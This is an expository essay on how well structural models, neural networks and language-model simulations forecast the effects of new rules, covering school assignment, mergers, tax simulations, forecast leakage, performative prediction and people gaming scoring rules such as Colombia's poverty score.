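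Suppose two firms sell similar products and each sells $100 - 2p + p'$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's. Both charge \$60, so each sells 40 units. If a firm raises its price by \$1, it gains \$1 on each of 40 units and loses the profit on 2. The gain and loss balance only if the profit per unit is \$20, so the analyst infers that each unit costs \$40.

A joint owner who raises one price by \$1 also loses 2 units, but wins one of them back through the other product. With both prices at $p$, the best price satisfies

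$$100 - p = p - 40,$$

so $p = 70$. The simulation predicts that prices will rise by \$10, or 17%.

This forecast can fail even if the estimate of demand is perfect. If the merger cuts the unit cost to \$30, the price will rise only to \$65. If the two firms had already been secretly coordinating their prices, the unit cost must have been only \$20 and the profit per unit \$40. In that case the merger will not change the price. The old prices and sales fit both explanations, just as one set of first-price bids can fit different values.

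Pathak and Shi cite evidence that simulations of real changes have predicted poorly. In 2006 Craig Peters reported that simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict the ticket prices that followed. In 2008 Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken published estimates of how five mergers had affected consumer prices, and argued that such estimates differ markedly from those of structural models.

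Structural modellers reasonably reply that a forecast should be judged against an alternative, as Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston argued in 2010. This is why the Boston test included a heuristic. An authority that gives up simulation has to extrapolate from past mergers instead. Liran Einav and Jonathan Levin support more studies of past mergers but doubt that the results carry over from one merger to another.

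### Inputs, behaviour or rules

A forecast of a reform can fail because it uses wrong inputs, such as the number of applicants or a firm's costs, because it misjudges how people will behave, or because it misdescribes the rules. These errors need different remedies, so more data on preferences would not have helped the Boston forecast, whose estimates of preferences were already nearly right.

The decision tree that left out the payments in Mexico was wrong about behaviour, as were forecasts based on the assumption that advertisers would quickly learn to bid less in first-price auctions. In the merger example, the forecast could be wrong because costs fell unexpectedly, which is an error in the inputs, or because firms secretly coordinated, which is an error in the model of behaviour. An outsider who sees only that prices rose less than predicted can't tell which.

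Boston's errors all looked like wrong inputs, since they concerned the number and type of applicants, but two of the three largest came from the rules:

| What the forecast got wrong | Predicted | Actual | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children moving up from K1 to K2 | 1,482 | 2,051 | The city sometimes gives a child's programme a new code in the next grade, and the forecasters assumed it did not |
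| English learners among K2 applicants | 30.8% | 14.6% | Another city office changed the test of eligibility at the same time |
| New K2 applicants | 2,196 | 1,875 | Fewer children of that age, or more of them going to other schools |

The first of these errors was 19 times as large as the forecast's standard error, which measured how much the numbers had varied in the past and did not account for a misunderstanding about codes. Pathak and Shi think they might have foreseen this error, but they doubt that any outsider could have foreseen the new eligibility test, which surprised even the enrolment staff they were working with. The third error is partly an entry effect if families left for charter or private schools, but the researchers did not have the population data to check.

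The heuristic looked good in K2 only because its mistakes about families offset its mistakes about applicants. A forecaster can separate such errors after a reform by replacing one part of the forecast at a time with what actually happened, as was done in Boston. This requires keeping the original model, its inputs and its code.

### How few tests there are

Pathak and Shi know of only one earlier case in which researchers published a choice model's forecast before a change and then checked it. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden's team used people's existing journeys to predict how many would use BART, the new rail system in the San Francisco area. Pathak and Shi (2017), in an earlier version of *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, quote McFadden as later saying that the forecasts were quite accurate and that "we were lucky to be so accurate", given the size of the forecasts' standard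 errors.

In most other tests, including the one on PROGRESA, researchers hold back data that already exist. Such tests are useful, but a researcher can try several models and report the one that fits, or choose assumptions while knowing roughly what happened. Publishing the forecast before the outcome is known prevents both problems.

The reforms whose forecasts have been checked are not a random sample. A forecast can be checked only if the change goes ahead, so we can't check the forecasts for Boston's rejected plans, or a large predicted price rise from a merger that the authority blocked. Researchers chose PROGRESA because it had a randomised trial, which few programmes have. Boston had complete rankings, families with no reason to hide their preferences, and a fairly simple change, so the logit model probably did better there than we should expect it to do for a new voting method.

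Using the approach of Andrews and colleagues, a government could calculate how many past reforms it needs to bound the error of its next forecast. If the next reform is interchangeable with $n$ past reforms whose forecast errors are known, its error will be no larger than the largest past error with a probability of at least $n/(n+1)$. A 95% guarantee therefore requires 19 past reforms. Two reforms give 67%, and reforms to a railway and a school system are unlikely to be interchangeable.

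## Can large AI models learn how people respond to new rules?

A government with few comparable reforms to learn from could simulate thousands of reforms with a structural model and train a network on the results. It could also use a language model, which is trained on text describing many past reforms and can take the wording of a new one as input.

### Training a network on a simulated economy

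In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer on histories simulated from a New Keynesian model. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind large language models, and it learns which parts of a sequence matter for predicting what comes next. A New Keynesian model is a standard structural model in which prices adjust slowly, households and firms look ahead, and a central bank sets interest rates by a rule. Gupta and Imas then tested the transformer on parameter settings that were not in the training data.

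Over 50 simulated periods, its forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate almost matched the true paths, though it slightly underestimated the largest swings. It was worse at predicting the effects of a single shock, which is what policymakers usually want to know. It generally got the direction right at first and the rough size right in the long run, but in between its forecasts overshot, oscillated and sometimes changed sign. A linear regression on past values, like the equations Lucas criticized, had a mean squared error about ten times as large.

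Gupta and Imas later added that the transformer's inputs had included the economy's true parameters and its random shocks. The regression had only past values to work with. A simple economy shows how much the parameters help. Suppose the central bank sets the interest rate at $\phi$ times inflation, and the rate must also equal expected inflation plus a real return $r$ (all measured as deviations from their averages). If half of any deviation in $r$ carries over to the next quarter, inflation is

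$$\pi = \frac{r}{\phi - 0.5}.$$

When $\phi$ is 1.5, inflation equals $r$. A network trained only on that rule will forecast twice the correct inflation rate when $\phi$ rises to 2.5. But if $\phi$ is one of the inputs and the training data include values between 1.2 and 3, the network only has to learn how inflation varies with $\phi$, and 2.5 is within the range it was trained on. Such a network has learned to solve the researchers' model, which is useful but doesn't show whether the model is right.

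In a follow-up experiment, the transformer received only past values of the economy's variables. Its error was still well below that of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that aren't observed directly. A network like this can adapt to a new rule once it has some data produced under that rule. In our example, a few quarters of data would be enough to show that inflation now moves half as much as $r$, but a government still deciding whether to adopt the rule doesn't have that data.

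Gupta and Imas concluded that transformers weaken the Lucas critique for nearby policy changes but do not abolish it, and that economists should become more willing to learn structure from data. kawine, in *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, agreed, noting that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge in AI, for example in chess. But a chess engine can play out any position because the rules fix the result of every move, while simulating an economy under a new tax code requires first assuming how people will respond to it.

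### When a policy takes the economy somewhere new

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) measured how badly networks fail under a new policy when they have been trained on only one. DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, the family of structural models that includes the New Keynesian model. Xu built a benchmark, DSGE-Gym, from eight simulated economies. The networks had to predict next quarter's variables from this quarter's variables and next quarter's random shocks. This is easier than a real forecast because the inputs already describe an economy under the new policy.

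Xu trained several kinds of network under one policy and tested them under another. He then trained them again on the same number of examples from simulations with many policy settings and larger shocks. The table gives the transformer's errors under the new policy as multiples of how much the variables normally vary under the old one.

| Change of policy | Trained on the old policy only | Trained on many policies |
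|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Taxes and spending respond more strongly to public debt | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Central banks respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
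| Stricter euro area central bank (230-variable model) | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The errors in the first four rows are large because those policies move the economy's averages. For example, cheaper entry raises the typical number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, far outside the range of the old data. A stricter central bank, by contrast, keeps inflation closer to its usual level, so the economy stays within that range and the network hardly extrapolates. This fits Hendry's finding that shifts in averages do the most damage to forecasts. It also suggests that forecasters can make a rough check before a reform by asking whether it will push important quantities outside their past range.

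Training on many policies cut the transformer's error by a factor of 10 to 50 in the first four rows. Xu makes clear that the test policies lay within the range of those in the new training data, so the networks were interpolating between regimes they had seen. He did not run the harder test of withholding a band of policies from training and testing on it. His results therefore show that training on a wide range of policies helps, but leave open whether the networks can extrapolate.

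Xu's results also suggest that the size of the network matters less than the variety of the training data. When Xu trained a simple linear model on the same varied data, it had a lower error than the transformer under the new policy in all eight economies. In the economy with higher government spending, the linear model's error was 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the transformer.

Xu's simulated economies obey the same equations as the training data, but a real economy may not. If simulated taxpayers report the same share of their earnings at every tax rate, the network will forecast as though real taxpayers do too, and the simulated data could not reveal the mistake. Xu warns that such data can be "confidently wrong". A network trained this way is a fast copy of a structural model and makes the same assumptions about behaviour.

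One response is to add real data. Quarterly economic records rarely contain more than a few hundred observations, so *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a transformer trained on millions of simulated histories mixed with real data. The real data can correct the simulation for past conditions, but not for policies that nobody has tried. Another response is to keep the structural model and use the network to solve it. In *Neural Attention in Heterogeneous-Agent Economies* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, a transformer forecasts how the distribution of households will evolve, and the solution method uses that forecast to work out what each household should do. The model remains structural, so an analyst can still use it for new rules.

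### Learned households in a hand-built economy

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, define an economic world model as an AI agent's internal representation of how an economy works, which it can use to try out actions in simulation. As of November 2026, learning how a whole economy changes from one year to the next "remains difficult", they write, so they took the equations for those changes from economic theory and learned only how households behave.

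Networks trained on interviews from a US spending survey between 2014 and 2018 were tested on those from 2020 to 2024. The simulated and actual distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each prediction starts from what the same household had spent earlier, and the distributions can match even when the networks assign the wrong amounts to individual households.

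Forecasting a reform depends more on predicting how households *change* their behavior, and the networks were much worse at this. On Mi and colleagues' measure, lower is better, and predicting the average change for every household would score about 1. The networks scored 0.88 for changes in consumption and 0.94 for changes in hours worked, which means they explained about 22% and 11% of the variation between households.

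Starting from 2023 figures, the full model forecast output, consumption and capital for 2024 to within 0.8%. It did not predict the 2020 contraction. When the researchers imposed an 8% cut in working hours for that year, the model got the direction of the main changes right and produced a rebound in 2021 without further adjustment.

They also simulated a change in fiscal policy in which the government borrows heavily for a few years and then returns to its original path. They compared the results with those of an established structural model that Mark Gertler published in 1999. Consumption rose at first in both models, by 0.68% in the world model and 0.24% in Gertler's. But output rose by 0.10% in the world model and fell by 0.49% in Gertler's. Nobody has observed this policy, so the comparison can't show which model is right.

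There is reason to doubt the world model's predictions about new rules, because the networks that determine how its households respond to their own circumstances stay fixed whatever the government does. Lucas objected to the same assumption in the models of the 1970s, and learning the responses with a neural network doesn't remove the objection.

Mi and colleagues then let a language model use the world model to choose taxes. In a simulated scenario with an epidemic in 2020, GDP by 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose taxes without the world model. Working hours also rose 15%, mainly in response to lower income taxes. But the world model produced both the advice and the GDP figure, so the experiment doesn't test whether Americans would work 15% more.

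### Language models as taxpayers

Researchers can ask a language model to play the people affected by a rule, instead of training a network on economic data. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Each worker had an earning power drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acted as a planner, adjusting the tax rates for the seven US income brackets to try to raise a measure of social welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

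The planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the 2024 federal schedule, and a systematic search of nearby schedules found one that scored 114% higher than the federal schedule. Both results come from simulated workers, whose responses to taxes Karten and colleagues did not compare with those of real taxpayers.

Much of that response came from a formula that the researchers had written. In one version, a worker who works $l$ hours and keeps an income of $z$ after tax gets a utility of

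$$\frac{z^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l^{\delta}.$$

The prompts told each worker whether its last change of hours had raised or lowered this number, so the language model mostly served to search for the best hours. Ignoring rebates, a worker who pays a flat tax at rate $\tau$ does best with hours proportional to

$$(1-\tau)^{(1-\eta)/(\delta+\eta-1)}.$$

Suppose the tax rises from 20% to 30% and $\delta$ is 2. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the best hours fall by 4.4%, and if $\eta$ is 0.25, they fall by 7.7%. The predicted change in hours, which matters most for a tax reform, therefore depends on numbers that the analyst chooses, as in any structural model.

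The 93% gain comes from another version, in which the language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a tax schedule one bracket away from the one that suits a worker halves that worker's utility. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding the penalty, and the size of the gain depends on a small language model's judgement of what founders and teachers resent.

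### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Researchers have asked simulated and real people the same questions, mostly in surveys. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. About half of the participants also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. The researchers gave three language models a description of each participant, the headline and any label.

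The labels moved the ratings of all three models, as they had moved people's, but by very different amounts. Seeing labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with about 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.1% for the smaller Gemma 2 and 16.8% for a very small Llama model. People also rated headlines from their own political side about half a point higher than those from the other side, on a scale of 0 to 10. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, Gemma 36% and Llama none. A government usually knows already that a higher tax will make some people work less, so a model that gets only the direction right is of little use to it.

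Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that more capable models were not always better at predicting people's survey answers. They gave four models the age, sex, education and other characteristics of respondents to a US survey and to another covering 63 countries, and had the models predict each person's answers. They compared the results with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. On the US survey the best model only tied with the table, and on the international one every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

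The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated the influence of groups at least as much as the smallest one. In an election forecast, a simulated electorate that exaggerates party loyalty would probably transfer too many of Begich's votes to Palin, as the natural guess did.

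These results come from prompts that list a person's characteristics. Chen and colleagues make no claim about models trained on people's answers or given much more detailed life stories.

### Simulated people who turn into someone else

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing the rules in such a simulation can also change who the simulated participants were beforehand, which can't happen in a real experiment.

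A prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from everything in its context, including the treatment. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health-coaching programs. If one program talks about exercise in technical terms, the model may write its user's replies as those of a serious athlete, while the user of the other program becomes someone less active. Let $x$ stand for the unspecified traits and $a$ for the treatment. A randomised experiment measures

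$$\sum_x E(Y \mid a, x)\,P(x),$$

while the simulation returns

$$\sum_x E(Y \mid a, x)\,P(x \mid a).$$

For example, suppose that 20% of taxpayers are self-employed. Employees report all their earnings, while the self-employed report 80% at a tax rate of 20% and 70% at a rate of 30%. Raising the rate from 20% to 30% then lowers average reporting from 96% to 94%. But news stories about tax rises often feature business owners. If the prompt about the higher rate leads the model to make half of its simulated taxpayers self-employed, the simulated average will be 85%, and the analyst will report a fall of 11 points instead of 2. The extra 9 points come from a false entry effect, because the tax rise didn't actually make more people self-employed.

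To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people about things that the treatment could not have changed, such as race, citizenship and political party. They tested six models on survey questions, where each group saw a different leading statement, and on conversations about books and films, where an assistant praised or criticised the title. In most cases, the two groups' answers differed substantially. In the film conversations, the two models that the researchers expected to be worst at inferring hidden traits showed very little difference, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

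Their remedy is to specify more of the person's traits in advance. They draw extra details equally from the simulated people in both groups, then write the same details into the prompts for both. General facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first. Details related to the question usually reduced it, although one model barely improved in the conversations. The estimated treatment effects also changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that the first estimates were partly due to drift.

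### Changing the rules of a game

Experimental games let researchers change the rules and watch real people respond within days. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20.

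Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to do so should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects the other to ask for 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The number people choose suggests how many steps ahead they reason. If the range changes to, say, 1 to 10, a predictor that has only learned that 17 and 18 are popular will fail, but one that has learned how many steps people take can work out the new popular choices.

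The researchers gave language models prompts based on a theory of strategic reasoning, adjusted the prompts to match how people had played the original game, and checked them on other versions of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had tried. They then created games with new ranges of numbers and recruited new people to play them. The tuned models could predict play in these games too. This is encouraging because the rules were new and the predictions were tested against people's actual choices. However, the predictions relied partly on the theory and the human data, and the new games had the same basic structure as the old one. Unlike bidders and voters, players in such games also have no time to learn from each other.

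Without this kind of tuning, language models may play quite differently from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds them surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Plurality voting is partly a coordination game, since supporters of two similar candidates do better if they agree on one of them. A similar test for voting methods would give simulated voters the candidates and rules of Alaska's elections and compare their rankings with the ballots the state has published. No such test seems to have been published yet.

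### Asking for the forecast directly

A language model can also forecast what will happen to a policy without simulating anyone. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called PolicyCast from 1,260 policies on artificial intelligence and asked models to predict whether a bill would pass, whom a policy would affect, and whether it would help or harm them.

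For passage, the researchers used 99 bills, 38 of which had passed. The score averages the success rates on bills that passed and bills that failed, so guessing gives about 0.50.

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several models combined | 0.96 |

Reading a bill was less useful than knowing that US federal bills rarely pass. Earlier events helped, but 64% of the bills had none on record.

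A small model trained on earlier cases predicted who gains and loses better than much larger models that had only a prompt. Simulating each interested party separately gave worse predictions than asking about all of them at once, and letting the simulated parties talk to each other did not consistently improve the predictions. Le and colleagues also replayed 121 proposals that a simulated party had accepted. Without the proposal, the party took the proposed action 5.8% of the time. A full argument from its partner raised this to 35.5%, but merely listing the action as an option raised it to 40.5%. An analyst who asks simulated firms whether they would use a particular loophole may therefore get many of the yes answers because the question mentioned it.

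PolicyCast's correct answers about gains and losses came mostly from researchers' judgements and published expert analyses, some of which another language model had summarised. Two human judges labelled the same 90 cases and agreed on 72% of them. PolicyCast therefore tests whether a model can predict what informed people will say about a policy more than whether it can predict how people respond once the policy is in force.

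### Remembering the answer

The highest score in the table, 0.96, came from models whose training ended after the outcomes of 64% of the bills were known, so their training text may have included those outcomes. When information from after an event gets into a forecast of it, which researchers call *leakage*, the test measures memory as well as forecasting skill.

Suppose an analyst tests a language model on 100 past reforms, and its training text reports how 64 of them turned out. If the model repeats those 64 outcomes and gets 60% of the others right, it will score about 86%, but its expected accuracy on a future reform is 60%. The analyst can't easily tell recall from prediction by reading the model's reasoning, because a model trained on reports of Mary Peltola's 2022 victory in Alaska's ranked-choice election can produce a plausible argument about voters' second choices for why she would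 win.

Leakage can also come from the evidence in the prompt. Le and colleagues tried to supply only events from before each decision, but 229 of the events came from analyses published after the bill's date. People writing after a vote tend to pick the events that turned out to matter. The results of an experiment on people can also leak if they are in the training text. Any leakage of the survey data should have helped the models that Chen and colleagues tested, which makes the models' failures more informative.

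Invented games avoid the problem because nobody has played them before. Questions about the future also avoid it, and the best AI systems now do very well on them. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

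This is strong evidence that AI systems can forecast events under existing rules, but weaker evidence that they can forecast the effects of reforms. A question that closes within a few months can cover whether a legislature will pass a bill, but rarely how people will behave after a year under it. Advertising prices jumped when the auctions changed and took weeks to fall back, so the right answer to a question about a reform can depend on when the question closes. Average scores over many topics also don't show how well anyone did on the few questions about new rules. A more direct test would be to ask AI systems and professionals, before a state's first ranked election, what share of voters will rank only one candidate.

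## What happens when the predictor itself becomes part of the rules?

A forecast of how many borrowers will default has no effect on them if it only appears in a report, but if a bank uses it to set interest rates, it becomes one of the rules they face. The same is true of a score that a government uses to choose who gets a benefit or which businesses to inspect. Using such a predictor changes the mechanism that produced its training data, and each later version changes it again.

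Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they are about. In place of the usual fixed process, they put $D(\theta)$, the distribution of cases that results when an institution uses a model with parameters $\theta$. The average error of a model in use is then

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

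where $\ell$ is the error on a single case $Z$. The model appears twice, as the source of the predictions and as a cause of the data. Ordinary training ignores the second role.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the effects of making a predictor part of the rules go beyond Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A bank's forecast can lead to higher interest rates that cause more defaults, even if no borrower tries to game it.

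### Retraining on data the model has changed

Suppose a city predicts the percentage $\theta$ of its restaurants that will break hygiene rules, and sends out more inspectors when the prediction is higher. With no inspections, 30% would break the rules. For each percentage point in the prediction, the added inspections lower the violation rate by half a point, so the actual rate is $30 - 0.5\theta$ percent.

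The city trains its model on years without inspections, and the model predicts a rate of 30%. The city inspects based on that prediction, and the rate falls to 15%. The next year the retrained model predicts 15%, so the city inspects less and the rate rises to 22.5%. With further retraining, the predictions move to 22.5%, then 18.75%, and eventually settle at 20%, where the prediction and the actual rate agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. It is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

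Now suppose each percentage point of predicted violations deters 1.2 percentage points of actual violations. A stable prediction still exists, at 13.6%, but retraining doesn't reach it. A prediction of 30% drives violations to zero, so the next prediction is 0%, inspections stop, and violations return to 30%. Even a city that starts at 14% moves away from the stable point, with successive predictions of 13.2%, 14.2%, 13.0% and 14.4%.

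Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and $\beta$ limits how fast that function's slope changes when the model or the data change. For squared error on a single number, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the outcome must move by less than one point for each point the prediction moves. A response of 0.5 points meets this condition, but a response of 1.2 points does not. They also showed that the condition is tight, since in some cases where it fails, retraining never settles.

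One experiment used credit records for 18,357 people and simulated borrowers who could change three of their ten recorded features. With repeated retraining, the model stopped changing within a few rounds when the borrowers responded weakly to it, but kept changing when they responded strongly.

A stable model need not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that it itself produces. Suppose that the city applies its prediction to each restaurant, which either breaks the rules or doesn't, and measures squared error. If $p = 0.3 - 0.5\theta$ is the actual rate, the expected error is

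$$p(1-p) + (p-\theta)^2 = 0.3 - 1.1\theta + 2\theta^2.$$

The average prediction error across restaurants is smallest when the city predicts that 27.5% of them will break the rules, although only 16.25% then do. Overstating the risk brings in more inspectors, who make violations rarer and so easier to predict. Retraining never leads to this prediction, because it always corrects the overstatement. The stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly to predictions, but can be far apart when they respond strongly.

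### Changing the score at a cost

Performative prediction describes only how much the data shift. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models why they shift. In its game, a "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" can then change her features, at a cost, before being classified. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features and, because it moves first, can allow for these changes when choosing the classifier.

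Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose credit scores are at least 60 before they try to raise them. A loan is worth €500 to each applicant, and each extra point costs €50 in fees and trouble, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get one. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 60, everyone who starts at 50 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a cut-off of 70, only those who start at 60 or more do, as the bank intended.

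Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that get as close as desired to the lowest possible error for a natural class of cost functions. For general cost functions, even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

The higher cut-off also makes qualified applicants pay. If qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them now have to buy points, spending an average of €250 each. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the expected cost to qualified people the *social burden*, which here is €62.50 per qualified applicant.

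A single cut-off also fails if people face different costs. Suppose the aim is to admit applicants who start with a score of at least 60. Some can raise their scores for €25 a point and can afford 20 points, while others can afford only 10. A cut-off of 70 admits the first group from 50 upwards. A cut-off of 80 admits that group only from 60 upwards, but shuts out applicants in the second group who start between 60 and 70. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that the good results of Hardt and colleagues don't carry over to groups with different costs.

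Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, but it requires different knowledge. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction assumes that responses change smoothly with the model, while strategic classification starts from what people want. Strategic classification is therefore closer to a structural model and can be wrong in the same ways.

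### Gaming and improvement

Applicants in the bank example raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. Changing the score but not the outcome is called *gaming*, and changing both is called *improvement*. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives an example of improvement in which an exam leads students to study and so to learn.

Suppose that in a lender's old records, the default rate is one point lower for each unit less of debt and each unit more of phone use. Lower debt helps people repay, while phone use is only a sign of a steady income. If borrowers respond to the score by cutting their debt and increasing their phone use by two units each, the model predicts that defaults will fall by four points, but they fall by two.

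A lender could prevent gaming by using only features that cause repayment, but it would lose the information in the other features. Gaming can also help accuracy when the people a programme wants to reach find a behaviour easier to change than other people do, because their response helps to identify them.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 on their housing, utilities, education and household make-up. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality ran the interviews and processed the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

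Municipal officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. Before then, the distribution of scores had no clear break at the cut-off of 47. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, show no such break.

Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical scores on all four components. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% fell below the cut-off and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded some 45,000 interviews in a single day, from different neighbourhoods, all with a score of 31.

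The evidence suggests that the manipulation was mostly by officials rather than families. The same supervisors and data entry staff handled the 45,000 interviews, and the break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. Before the formula came out, when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, the number of interviews rose sharply near elections. So a model of how poor families respond to a score would have missed most of what happened. In a later version of their study, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, Camacho and Conover estimated that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

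Households can manipulate scores too. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) studied a nationwide welfare score in the country of Georgia and found a sizeable cluster of households at a benefit cut-off, which they attribute to manipulation by the households themselves. Other researchers found individuals manipulating the second version of Colombia's score.

### A scoring rule that expects people to respond

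Many lenders in Kenya decide whether to grant small loans based on how applicants use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lenders and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

In some weeks the app only recorded behaviour. In others it paid people to change one thing, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From the responses the researchers estimated what each behaviour costs to change. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour and the cost of shifting it by $m$ units is $\tfrac{1}{2}cm^2$, the best shift is $m = \beta/c$. The *strategy-robust* rule chooses its weights to fit what people will do after that shift:

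$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta\left(x + \frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $y$ is the payment the researchers would like to make, $x$ is natural behaviour, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

If gaming shifted everyone by the same amount, the rule's constant term would absorb the shift and the rule would lose no accuracy. It loses accuracy because some people can game it more easily than others. The researchers estimated that gaming is twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th.

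Their standard rule for predicting income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and $c$ for texts was 0.035. A typical person would therefore be expected to send about 11 fewer texts, and someone who finds gaming twice as easy about 23 fewer, which earns the second person 4.5 cents more for skill at gaming. The robust rule cut the weight to 0.107 cents, which reduces this gap to 0.3 cents. The gap is proportional to the square of the weight, so a moderate cut in the weight removes most of it.

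In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomized whether the app used the standard or the robust rule and whether people saw the formula. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what people received and what they should have received, across all traits.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown | Forecast with formula shown |
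|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | \$3.78 | \$4.64 | \$7.78 |
| Strategy-robust | \$3.71 | \$4.13 | \$4.02 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule with its formula shown did only 9.3% worse than the standard rule did with its formula hidden. People who had to guess the formula mostly guessed badly, and 61% of the estimated shifts in their behaviour went against the rule's incentives. When people could see the formula, 75% of the shifts matched the incentives.

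The last column tests the behavioural model. The model forecast the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated how much people would game the standard rule, so the robust rule's error was only \$0.51 lower than the standard rule's, rather than the forecast \$3.76. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the stakes were a few dollars a week. Borrowers with more money at stake and more time to learn might make the predictions worse.

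Asking people to predict how others would respond was a poor substitute for the experiment. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers for predictions. Their answers implied that calls with strangers were about 1.5 times as hard to manipulate as outgoing texts, but the ratio in the experiment was 55.

### What retraining can and cannot repair

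Most institutions keep the formula secret and retrain, without modelling the response or running such experiments. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach in an example they chose to show how badly it can go. The right decision depends mainly on one easily gamed behaviour, and half the people find gaming ten times easier than the rest do. The table gives average squared errors.

| Rule | Weight on the main behaviour | Error on its training data | Error in use |
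|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The standard rule rewards the main behaviour, so people inflate it and it becomes uninformative. Retraining drops the main behaviour and moves its weight to other behaviours, which people then inflate. Nobody now has a reason to game the main behaviour, so it becomes informative again and the next retraining brings it back. Every version looks accurate on its own training data.

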